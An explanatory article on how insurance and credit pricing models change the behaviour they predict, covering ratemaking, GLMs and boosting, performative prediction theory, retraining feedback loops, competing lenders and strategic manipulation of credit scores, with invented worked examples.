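# Feedback loops in insurance and credit pricing: models that change the behavior they predict

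## How predictions become prices in insurance and lending

Insurers and lenders sell products whose cost they learn only after the sale. A car insurer that sells a year of cover in January does not know whether the driver will crash in June, and a bank makes a loan before it knows whether the borrower will repay. Both therefore base their prices on predictions. They fit a statistical model to records of past customers, relating each customer's characteristics to what that customer cost, and use the model to estimate what a new applicant will cost. Charging each customer according to this estimate is called risk-based pricing.

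Prices also affect customers. A driver who gets a high quote may go to a competitor, give a different address or drive less. A borrower who pays a high interest rate has less money left for repayments. The firm records what happened to the customers it kept, under the prices it charged, and fits its next model to those records. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that deploying the model changes the data it predicts. The strength of the effect depends partly on how the firm turns predictions into prices.

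### From past claims to a premium

Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, start with two averages. Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of insured units (for cars, a unit is one car insured for one year). Severity is the average size of a claim. Their product is the expected claim cost per policy, called the pure premium. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, gives the example of an insurer with 2,000,000 insured units, 100,000 claims and $300 million in losses. The frequency is 5%, the severity is $3,000, and the pure premium is $150.

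The premium has to cover more than claims. Suppose that investigating and settling claims adds $30 per policy, which brings the expected cost to $180. In another of Werner and Modlin's examples, an insurer with that expected cost also spends a fixed $20 on each policy for things like printing and data entry, loses 15% of every premium dollar to expenses such as premium taxes, and aims for a profit of 5%. The premium P then has to satisfy

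P = 180 + 20 + 0.15P + 0.05P,

so P = 200 / 0.80 = $250.

That is the price for an average customer. To price a particular one, the insurer multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic that predicts claims. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated car insurance data in which the starting frequency is again 5%. A 17-year-old man has 4.65 times that risk and a 17-year-old woman has 2.55 times. With claims of $3,000 each, the young man's pure premium would be about $698 instead of $150.

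The data behind these figures are old by the time the price applies. Suppose an insurer uses accidents from 2011 to price one-year policies sold throughout 2015. Accidents under those policies will happen, on average, at the end of 2015, four and a half years after the average accident in the data. If claim costs per policy rise by 1% a year, the actuary multiplies the old losses by 1.01 to the power 4.5, an increase of about 4.6%. Werner and Modlin also list past rate changes and changes in the mix of customers among the reasons for adjusting old data, so actuaries already know that earlier prices affect the records they use.

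In the United States, insurers usually also have to submit their rates to a state regulator. According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on Personal Auto Insurance Markets and Technological Change* (2025), 28 states and the District of Columbia had some form of "file-and-use" rule for car insurance as of 2019, which lets insurers start charging new rates before the regulator approves them.

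### From a default probability to an interest rate

A lender decides whether to lend and at what rate. Its model estimates the probability that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest rule for turning this estimate into a decision: the lender sets the same threshold for everyone, approves applicants whose default probability is below it, and refuses the rest.

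The lender adds up the costs of each loan it approves. *Publication alert*, a summary of European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists the costs of capital, funding, operations and administration, and credit risk, along with competition and market conditions.

In this invented example, a lender is pricing a one-year loan of $10,000. Funding costs 4% of the loan, running the business costs 2%, and the owners expect a 1.5% return. The model predicts a 4% chance that the applicant will default, in which case the lender expects to lose 60% of the loan. The expected credit loss is therefore 0.04 × 0.60 = 2.4%, or $240, and adding the four components gives an interest rate of 9.9%. (The break-even rate is nearer 10.3%, because borrowers who default don't pay the interest either.) For an applicant with a 15% chance of default, the expected credit loss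 is 9% and the rate is 16.5%. But if the lender rejects anyone whose chance of default is above 12%, that applicant can't get a loan at any rate.

This arithmetic treats the default probability as a fixed property of the borrower. If a higher rate itself makes default more likely, a lender that raises the rate to cover a risk also increases that risk, and the calculated rate is too low to cover the expected losses.

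### The models, and how often firms refit them

The usual tool for pricing car and home insurance is the generalized linear model, or GLM. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (2016) described GLMs as widely used in insurance for households, especially among insurers of any size. A GLM for claim frequency typically has the form

expected frequency = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

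where the x's are the customer's characteristics and the b's are numbers that the actuary estimates from past data. Exponentials turn sums into products, so each characteristic multiplies the result by its own factor, as in the example of the 17-year-olds. Lenders have long used logistic regression, a GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, in which each characteristic multiplies the odds of default. A coefficient of 0.24, for instance, raises the odds by 27%.

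Gradient-boosted trees are the main newer alternative. A decision tree sorts customers by a few yes-or-no questions (under 25? lives in a city?) and assigns one number to each resulting group. Boosting builds a prediction out of many small trees:

1. Start with a crude prediction, such as the overall average.
2. Work out for each past customer in which direction, and how far, the prediction should move to reduce the error. When the error measure is the squared difference, this is just the gap between the outcome and the current prediction.
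3. Fit a small tree to those corrections and add a fraction of its output to the prediction.
4. Repeat, and stop when the error on data kept out of the fitting stops falling.

*Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* (2026) applies the same stepwise idea to insurance claims, with simpler building blocks such as straight lines and smooth curves. Trees have the advantage of picking up combinations, such as a young driver in a powerful car, that the builder of a GLM has to add by hand.

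A credit score summarizes a person's record of borrowing and repaying in one number. Lenders use it to predict default, and US insurers use it to predict claims. Chalk and colleagues describe how an actuary can first fit a separate credit model and then use its score as one input to the main pricing model. They call credit information highly predictive but controversial, and some states forbid insurers from using it to set rates.

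Survey figures on the newer methods are patchy, and some are already old. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, compile surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate. In 2021, 40% of the larger car insurers were using, planning to use or exploring machine learning to set rates; among home insurers in 2023, the share was 46%. Both surveys excluded GLMs, according to the NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), so the figures cover only newer methods. In Britain, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of financial firms were already using AI, up from 58% in 2022, but that covers every use, not only pricing.

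There is no standard interval for refitting a model. The 2021 edition of the Casualty Actuarial Society's GLM manual advises insurers to rebuild models periodically and refresh them with newer data in between, but it doesn't say how often. New rates typically stay in force for about a year, so insurers have an occasion to review their models roughly once a year. Cole and colleagues propose that regulators recommend a testing frequency, such as quarterly or yearly, because the NAIC's current guidance does not prescribe one.

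### Four ways a price changes later data

A price can alter a firm's next set of records in four ways: people report different information, change their behavior, or buy from another firm, and the firm records nothing about those it refuses. Theorists combine these effects in the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that appear once a firm deploys a model with parameters θ, but it matters a good deal to an insurer or a bank which of the four is at work.

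Customers can change what they report to insurers. A student who lives in the city center, for example, gives his parents' suburban address, where premiums are lower. His risk is the same, but the insurer now records a city driver's accidents under a suburban address. If enough people do this, the next model charges honest suburban residents more. Chalk and colleagues note that a discount can even become a surcharge once policyholders game it. Customers can also withhold claims. A driver who fears a higher premium pays for a dented bumper himself, and his record shows a year without an accident.

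Customers may also change their behavior. A driver whose insurer uses telematics, a device or phone app that records driving, may brake more gently, which lowers both the true risk and the predicted one. Economists use the term moral hazard for changes in behavior caused by a contract's terms. The textbook case is a change for the worse, as when the owner of a fully insured bicycle stops locking it. A loan's price can also affect whether the borrower defaults, without any carelessness on the borrower's part. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a high rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate strains the borrower's budget and causes the default, and the bank's records then confirm the prediction.

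Prices also affect who buys. Suppose half the drivers in a town cost $100 a year in claims and half cost $300, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everybody $200. Some of the lower-cost drivers decide the cover is not worth it and leave. The average cost of those who remain rises above $200, the insurer raises its price, and more of the lower-cost drivers leave. This is adverse selection, a change in who buys at a given price that makes costlier customers a larger share of the pool. According to the Federal Insurance Office, a common cause is that an insurer ignores a characteristic its competitors use, and so keeps the customers whom the competitors charge more.

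The usual checks can miss adverse selection. Actuaries often test a model by cross-validation, fitting it to part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. If the model underprices a small group, the average error hardly changes, because the group contains few policies. Once the model is in use, the low price attracts more of that group, and Chalk and colleagues warn that results can then be far worse than the test suggested. A new mix of customers causes problems when the new customers differ from the old ones in some way that the model leaves out. An insurer with the right factor for young drivers, for example, can take on many more of them and still price them correctly.

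A firm's decisions also limit what it can learn about the people it turns away. A bank that rejects the applicant with a 15% default probability never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for customers whom earlier decisions accepted. If the model is too generous to a bad borrower, the loss appears in the next data set and the bank can correct the model. But the bank has no record of how a good borrower it rejected would have repaid, so refitting the model on the same kind of data will not correct excessive harshness. Insurers have the same problem. For example, a company that has always declined coastal homes has no coastal claims to learn from when it decides to start insuring them.

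It is hard to tell from ordinary business records whether a contract changed customers' behavior or attracted customers who already behaved that way. For example, customers with generous cover may make more claims because the cover made them careless or because careless people chose it, and the claims file looks the same in both cases.

### Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and the wrong objective

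Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, helps explain why a relationship in past data may fail once a firm acts on it. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a suburban address becomes a less reliable predictor of fewer accidents once drivers have a reason to fake one. Insurance pricing is vulnerable to this problem because, as the Federal Insurance Office explains, the US actuarial standard on risk classification lets actuaries use characteristics that correlate with claims without showing that they cause them. A customer may therefore change such a characteristic without changing the risk.

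The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, is the argument that a relationship estimated under one set of rules may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the rules they face. Claims data from policies with a $500 deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays) reflect how people drive and claim with $500 at stake. An insurer that raises the deductible to $2,000 cannot assume those patterns will continue, even if every customer is honest.

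Both ideas concern predictions that go wrong. A prediction can also be accurate and serve the wrong end. Actuaries usually fit a claims model by minimizing its deviance, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) does. For claim counts, with y the number of claims a customer made and ŷ the number predicted, the deviance is

D = 2 Σ [ y log(y/ŷ) − (y − ŷ) ].

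The prediction error is zero when every prediction matches the outcome and grows as they diverge. Its formula does not include the price, the number of people who buy, or how the price affects them.

An insurer's profit depends on more than how well it predicts claims. An insurer with an excellent claims model can still lose money if its expenses are too high or its best customers leave, and it may make more by charging above cost where customers are unlikely to shop around. The public has different goals. US state law requires rates that are not "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", so prices must be fair but also high enough for insurers to pay claims. In the European Union, according to an explanatory note from the European Banking Authority, a credit check should protect borrowers from loans they cannot afford, as well as protecting the lender. People also disagree about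 what is fair. Actuaries argue that using more predictive characteristics reduces how much safer drivers subsidize riskier ones, while consumer and minority rights groups answer that some of those characteristics carry the economic effects of racism into prices.

Objective misspecification is a gap between what a system optimizes and what its owner or society wants. Baumann sees this gap as the core problem of automated decisions, since developers typically optimize for accuracy and efficiency rather than the values that society expects the systems to respect. For example, an insurer that measures risk by counting claims counts none for a driver who had no accident and none for a driver who hit a wall and paid for the repair himself. The insurer's costs are also the same in both cases, so only a regulator who wants safer roads has reason to care about the difference.

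## What happens when a pricing model is retrained on customers it has already priced

When a higher interest rate itself makes default more likely, each refit of a lender's model changes the defaults that the next refit will use. In this invented example, a lender serves a large group of similar borrowers and quotes a single default probability p for all of them. A higher p means a higher interest rate and so more defaults. The share of borrowers who default is

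0.06 + 0.25p.

With no charge for default risk, 6% would default. Every percentage point on the quote adds a quarter of a point.

The lender first prices its loans using p = 0.06, and 7.5% of the borrowers default. Its analysts refit the model to the new records, which raises the quote to 0.075. The interest rate rises with it, and 7.88% of the next borrowers default. Further refits give 0.0788 and 0.0797, and the quote settles at 0.08, because 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.08. Each refit removes three quarters of the remaining gap between the quote and 0.08.

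The model correctly predicts that 8% of borrowers will default, but only 6% would default if the lender didn't add a charge for risk. Refitting the model to the latest data returns 8% again. That data can't show how many defaults the charge causes, because every borrower in it paid the charge.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory of such loops. In the example, the model's parameters θ are the single number p, and the distribution map D(θ) gives, for each p, a population in which each borrower defaults with probability 0.06 + 0.25p. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits one record z, and the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

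PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula, once in the model under test and once in the source of the data. Ordinary machine learning holds the data fixed. So does a lender that refits its model, since it takes the latest records as given and looks for the best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns it unchanged, like the quote of 0.08. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. A stable model isn't always optimal, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In a lending version of their example, suppose that 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay if the lender quoted a neutral 50% for both, and that each point by which a quote departs from 50% moves actual repayment a quarter of a point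 in the same direction. The stable model quotes 76.7% and 23.3%, and both quotes match actual repayment. The optimal model quotes 90% and 10%, while actual repayment is 80% and 20%. Its quotes are each off by ten points, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because individual outcomes are easier to predict when a group's repayment rate is closer to 0% or 100%.

A lender can check whether its model is stable by collecting data under that model, refitting, and seeing whether another model fits the data better. It can't check for optimality this way, because data collected under one model generally don't show how borrowers would have behaved under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing the lender observes there contradicts the model.

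### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions.

- The loss is strongly convex, with constant γ. Plotted against the parameters it curves upward like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ, so there is a single best fit and a small change in the data moves it only a little.
- The loss is smooth, with constant β. Its gradient, meaning its slope with respect to the parameters, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.
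- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most εd. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the records to turn one population into the other.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance.

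The proof bounds the difference between two models after one retraining. If the models differ by d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. This changes the gradient by at most βεd, and the curvature of the loss limits the resulting change in the best fit to βεd/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the models closer together. The lender in the example uses squared error, (y − p)², as its loss, so β and γ are both 2 and the limit on ε is 1. Its ε is 0.25, so each refit leaves a quarter of the gap.

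The same arithmetic shows why a slope of 1 or more would prevent convergence. If the default rate is a + bp and p* is the stable quote, then

pₜ₊₁ − p* = b(pₜ − p*),

so each refit multiplies the gap by b. With a slope of exactly 1, the default rate is 0.06 + p. No quote can match that, and each refit adds six points until everybody defaults. Negative slopes are possible too, for instance if the lender gives smaller loans to people it thinks risky. Take a default rate of 0.25 − 1.5p, which has a stable quote at 0.10. A lender that starts at 0.09 goes to 0.115, then 0.0775, then 0.134, and the swings keep growing. At a slope of −1 they would stay the same size forever.

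So a stable quote can exist even if retraining never reaches it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the question of existence was answered earlier, in 1954, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately by Herbert Simon. They showed that if the outcome responds continuously to a published forecast, some forecast will come true after publication. The 2020 theorem requires more than continuity, but it also shows that retraining reaches a stable quote and how quickly.

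Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ,

where L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The bound is reassuring when feedback is weak and the loss curves steeply. In the lender's case L_z is 1, which gives a bound of 0.25. The true gap is 0.08, since the quote with the lowest loss is zero. A promise that the stable quote lies within 25 percentage points of the optimal one is of little use to a business with single-digit default rates.

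### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues built a counterexample for each condition. The one for strong convexity is the most surprising because it works however weak the feedback is. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be βyθ, and let the outcome y equal εθ, where β and ε are positive. When θ is positive, outcomes are positive and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes outcomes negative, and then the best fit is 1. Retraining flips the model between the two forever, because the loss is linear in θ and even a slight slope puts the best fit at one end of the range. This matters for lenders that use logistic regression, whose loss is convex but need not be strongly convex. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty on large coefficients to make the loss strongly convex.

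If a small change in the model can make the data jump, a stable model may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the model's prediction θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Repeated retraining then makes θ alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Lenders use cutoffs, so a small change in the threshold can flip an applicant's decision, but the population as a whole can still change smoothly. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) bound the sensitivity for a bank that approves everyone above a credit-score threshold. It is at most λB, where λ is the effect of receiving a loan on a person's chance of repaying and B is the greatest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that chance by 10 percentage points, and moving the threshold by 0.01 flips the decision for at most 2% of applicants, the sensitivity is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Sensitivity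 can be higher for a bank with many applicants near its threshold.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, fit each new model to data from earlier rounds as well as the latest, and prove that this converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. If the lender with the slope of −1.5 fits each quote to the pooled defaults of its last two rounds, the older data damp the overshoot and the quote slowly approaches 0.10. Pooling doesn't make the quote converge for a lender with a slope of 1.2, because its quote climbs steadily and older data only slow the climb.

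*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) goes further and gives an algorithm for convex losses that allows any distribution map, even a discontinuous one. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) reports that Farina and Perdomo proved in 2026 that a suitable random mixture of deployed models is approximately stable even when the response is not smooth. In the jumping example, a lender could toss a coin to choose between a value just below one half and one just above it, and no single value would fit the pooled data noticeably better.

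### Changes in the data that the model did not cause

In the 2020 theory, the deployed model determines the data completely. Real default rates also rise in recessions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let the data in round t be a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a population that changes over time for reasons of its own and αₜ is its share. The condition for retraining to keep up becomes ε < γ/((1 − α_min)β), where α_min is the smallest share in any round. The larger the part of the data that ignores the model, the stronger the response can be in the rest.

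Suppose half of the loans in the lender's records are ones it bought from another bank and can't reprice, and 6% of those default. At a quote of p, the overall default rate is then 0.06 + 0.125p, and the quote settles at 0.0686. This is too low for the loans the lender does price, of which 7.7% default, because the bought loans lower the average. If a recession then doubles defaults on the bought loans to 12%, the stable quote rises to 0.103, and the next refit moves the lender's quote seven eighths of the way there.

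One such jump does little harm, but a lender in an erratic economy is always fitting its model to the previous round's conditions. Lee and Zrnic measure the harm as the total extra loss compared with deploying each round's stable model. For plain retraining, their bound on this loss grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Outside influences therefore make the feedback loop safer, but they also make the stable model harder to track.

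### Several lenders at once

Competition can violate a different assumption of the theorem, that a small change in θ changes the data only slightly. If two lenders charge 6% and one cuts its rate to 5.99%, borrowers who compare prices all move to the cheaper one. That tiny change in θ completely changes the lender's data, so no finite ε can bound the effect. *Multi-Agent Performative Prediction Beyond the Insensitivity Assumption* (2025) argues that low sensitivity usually fails in competitive markets for this reason.

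The revised version of that paper, *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025), models two banks that compete for mortgages. Each bank lends either leniently at a high rate or strictly at a low rate. Borrowers take the lowest rate they qualify for and pick at random if the banks tie. The table shows one bank's average profit per applicant, calculated with the paper's payoff formula and invented numbers: $100 loans, repayment probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a lenient cutoff of 0.50 with a 30% rate, and a strict cutoff of 0.75 with a 10% rate.

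| This bank | Rival is lenient at 30% | Rival is strict at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient at 30% | $18.1 | $10.9 |
| Strict at 10% | $20.9 | $10.5 |

Each bank does better by choosing a different cutoff from its rival's. One lends cheaply to the safest quarter of applicants, and the other lends at 30% to people the first refuses. But if the strict cutoff is 0.70 instead of 0.75, it is the more profitable choice whatever the rival does. Both banks then choose it, and applicants between 0.50 and 0.70 can't borrow from either.

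Wang and colleagues assume that the banks learn by exponential weights, meaning that each bank chooses at random and shifts its probabilities toward whichever option has been earning more. They prove that the choices settle down in games of this kind, though in some cases only if the banks adjust slowly enough. The outcome can depend on where the banks start. In the table's market, the starting point determines which bank becomes the expensive one, whereas under the single-lender theorem there is only one stable model. The payoffs are stylized, though. Returned principal is counted as a gain, so a bank breaks even when it lends at zero interest to a borrower with an even chance of repaying.

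Competition also limits what any one firm can do to its customers. *Performative Power* (2022) measures how far a firm can steer people through its choice of model, and finds that this power falls to zero when two firms compete for customers who always take the better offer. Market prices can still push borrowers into default, even when no single firm has the power to steer them.

Lenders can affect each other's data without competing for customers, for example when the same people owe money to all of them. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro record these influences in a matrix whose entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how far a change in lender j's model can move lender i's best fit. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance each round, once the disturbance's initial pattern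 has faded.

Suppose two lenders share the borrowers of the first example, and each lender's quote adds 0.25p to the default rate. The spectral radius is then 0.5, both quotes settle at 0.12, and prices cause half of all defaults. With four such lenders, the spectral radius reaches 1 and the quotes climb without settling. Yet a lender that varied only its own quote would measure a slope of 0.25, which looks harmless. One-way influence doesn't have this effect. If a large bank's prices strain a small bank's customers but not the reverse, a change in the large bank's prices doesn't feed back to it through the small bank.

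Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases above the threshold in which every lender that relies only on its own information steadily accumulates losses. The losses continue for longer when the spectral radius is closer to 1. Piliouras and Yu had already shown in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) that several predictors of the same outcome can go from stable to mathematically chaotic if they update too aggressively.

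### Statistical error that travels around the loop

A real lender fits its model to a finite number of loans, so every quote contains some error. That error affects the next round's prices and therefore its data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in each new model into chance variation in the latest sample and error inherited from earlier rounds, and derives confidence regions that account for both. In the lender's example, the inherited error eventually adds only about 3% to the standard error of the quote. With a slope of 0.9, it would make the standard error 2.3 times as large. In the paper's experiments, conventional confidence regions can miss the stable model far more often than their stated confidence level implies.

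Lenders and insurers may also want a range for an individual outcome. Conformal prediction sets the range using the model's errors on data kept out of the fitting. The range covers a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%, as long as they come from the same population as that data, but repricing changes the population. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro ask how much data a firm needs for ranges that hold at the stable model. Part of their proof uses a default rate of the form a + Lθ, the same as the lender's, for which the stable quote is a/(1 − L). An error of 0.003 in a becomes an error of 0.004 in the stable quote when L is 0.25, and of 0.03 when L is 0.9. The sample needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, a firm needs about 1.8 times as many loans at 0.25, 4 times at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.9. For L of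 1 or more, no amount of data can guarantee coverage in every case unless the range includes every possible outcome.

In another test, on credit scoring, applicants altered their data in response to the model. The prediction ranges were meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Ranges based on the old data fell well short of that as applicants responded more strongly. Ranges based on data collected after retraining stayed close to 90% but were wider.

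### Nobody has measured the distribution map

All of these results depend on the distribution map D(θ), which lenders don't know. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no work that has collected such a map by deploying a series of models and recording the data under each. The record would cover only the models that had been tried. Gathering it could be costly or unethical, and it would be slow because a lender may wait years to see who defaults. Existing credit data can't replace it because, as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out, the standard data sets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule, so they can't be used to estimate how applicants respond to a change in policy.

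Researchers have simulated how applicants respond to credit models. Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 records from a public credit data set and let applicants alter three of ten characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines. To represent strategic behavior, a formula shifted each applicant's data by the model's coefficients times ε, a number the researchers chose. Retraining converged when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The formula left actual defaults unchanged, so the experiment omits the effect in the paper's opening example, where a bank's high interest rates cause defaults. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) starts from FICO credit-score data and also updates the scores by an assumed rule.

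These simulations test the mathematics. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, for example, a version of retraining that takes one small step per round converged for small ε, even though none of the ε values tested met the theorem's condition. The condition is therefore stricter than some problems need. But the simulations provide no evidence about how strongly borrowers respond to a lender.

A lender can retrain its model and see that its quotes have stopped moving without knowing D(θ), but it needs D(θ) to predict whether they will stop or to work out how many defaults its prices cause. In principle, it can estimate how defaults respond to its quotes from successive refits. In the example, the default rate rose from 7.5% to 7.875% when the quote rose from 0.06 to 0.075, which gives the slope of 0.25. With 10,000 loans per round, however, the standard error of that rise is about as large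 as the rise itself. The lender would need some 40,000 loans in each round for the rise to be twice its standard error, and a slight change in the economy between rounds could produce the same rise without any feedback.

Real data are easier to find where a prediction changes only the outcome, not people's recorded characteristics. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses records from the German public employment service, where a prediction of long unemployment makes a person more likely to get a training place. In credit, lenders can isolate the effect of a price by charging similar borrowers different rates at the same time. Gao and colleagues' method relies on small deliberate changes of this kind to estimate how the data change in response, and a few lenders have gone further and set interest rates at random.

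## When applicants change their data to get a better price

A firm may be able to calculate part of its distribution map before it deploys a model. If applicants alter their data only when a better decision is worth more to them than the money and effort the change takes, a firm that knows both amounts can predict how each applicant will respond to any rule it might adopt. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modeled this as a game and gave the field its name. Its opening example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. Once parents know that the school counts books, they can buy books they never read.

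The firm moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to the data it accepts and 0 to the rest. A person whose true data are x then presents the data x′ that maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of turning x into x′, as a fraction of what acceptance is worth. The firm wants its decisions to match the ones it would have made from the true data. Because it knows how people will respond, it can allow for the response before it publishes anything. In other words, it looks for the performatively optimal rule.

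### A cutoff that applicants can reach

Suppose a loan is worth $100 to every applicant, and applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 600 to 800. Only those with 700 or more will repay. Anyone can buy extra points for $2 each, for instance by opening accounts they don't need, but the points don't make them more likely to repay.

If the lender sets its cutoff at 700, an applicant with 660 will spend $80 to raise her score by 40 points and get a loan worth $100 to her. Anyone up to 50 points short will do the same (assuming that people who would just break even go ahead), so the lender accepts everybody from 650 up. If it raises the cutoff to 750, an applicant with 700 would still break even, but anyone with a lower score would lose money. The lender then accepts exactly the people it wanted, those who started at 700 or above. But a qualified applicant with 720 has to spend $60 on extra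 points, from which the lender learns nothing, to get a loan she could have had without spending anything if nobody gamed the score.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm can get as close as it likes to the best possible accuracy, using a reasonable amount of data, when the cost of changing data is "separable", meaning that it equals the price of the new data minus the value of the old. Buying 50 more books is an example. For general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to do it quickly in every case.

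### Who pays for a stricter cutoff

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures the harm to qualified applicants. Its "social burden" is the average minimum that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. In the example, this burden rises faster than the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants who get a loan | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
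| 700 | those scoring 650 to 699 | $0 |
| 725 | those scoring 675 to 699 | $6.25 |
| 750 | none | $25 |

Each step excludes the same number of unqualified applicants, but the second adds three times as much burden as the first. Milli and colleagues prove that a trade-off between accuracy and burden is unavoidable when data associated with a higher chance of repayment are harder for applicants to reach. Any cutoff more accurate than the one a lender would choose if no applicants changed their data also imposes a higher burden, and the most accurate cutoff imposes the highest burden of all those worth considering. They argue that lenders should often choose a cutoff between these two.

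A lender that just retrains may end up in between anyway. With the cutoff at 700, its records show a crowd of borrowers at exactly 700, almost all of whom default. It raises the cutoff by a point, the crowd moves to 701, and so on. By the time the cutoff reaches 725, the crowd consists of people who started between 675 and 725, and half of them repay. If a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses, the lender has no reason to raise the cutoff further. Every cutoff from 725 to 750 is stable in this way, though only 750 is optimal for the lender. Milli and colleagues show that the stable cutoffs generally form a range with the optimal one at the top, so qualified applicants are usually better off under the lower stable cutoffs than under the optimal one.

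The burden also depends on the cost of raising a score by one point, which can differ between people. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups with different costs and a firm that must apply the same rule to both. Suppose half of the applicants pay $4 a point because they have less money, time or advice. They can raise their scores by only 25 points, so a cutoff of 750 shuts out qualified applicants in this group with scores of 700 to 724. A cutoff of 725 lets them all in, but it also admits unqualified low-cost applicants with scores of 675 to 699. At 740, the lender wrongly accepts low-cost applicants with scores of 690 to 699 and wrongly refuses high-cost applicants with scores of 700 to 714.

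A lender makes the same number of errors at every cutoff from 725 to 750, so a lender that only counts errors has no reason to prefer one of these cutoffs over another. Hu and colleagues prove that cutoffs outside this range are worse for the lender, however it weighs mistaken acceptances against mistaken refusals. Within the range, everyone accepted by mistake is in the low-cost group, and everyone refused by mistake is in the high-cost group.

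Groups can bear different burdens even if each point of improvement costs them the same. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff would leave a larger share of them needing to raise their scores. The study used real scores but assumed the cost of raising them, so it doesn't measure how much people actually spend to do so.

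A subsidy for the high-cost group can hurt applicants in both groups. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 725 and then offers to pay half of the high-cost group's expenses. Everyone can now raise their score by up to 50 points, so the lender can raise the cutoff to 750 and make no mistakes. A high-cost applicant with a score of 710 used to pay $60 to gain 15 points and now pays $80 to gain 40. Nobody in that group pays less than before, and the low-cost group is worse off too. Hu and colleagues give a case in which the lender pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and no applicant in either group is better off. The stricter cutoff causes the harm, so a lender can avoid it by keeping the old one.

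### When the change is real

In these examples, only the score changes, but some of the things customers do to get a lower price also lower their risk. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe an insurer that predicts claims from a car's color and its number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Choosing another color is gaming because it changes the prediction but not the true risk, while installing safety features changes both and is therefore improvement.

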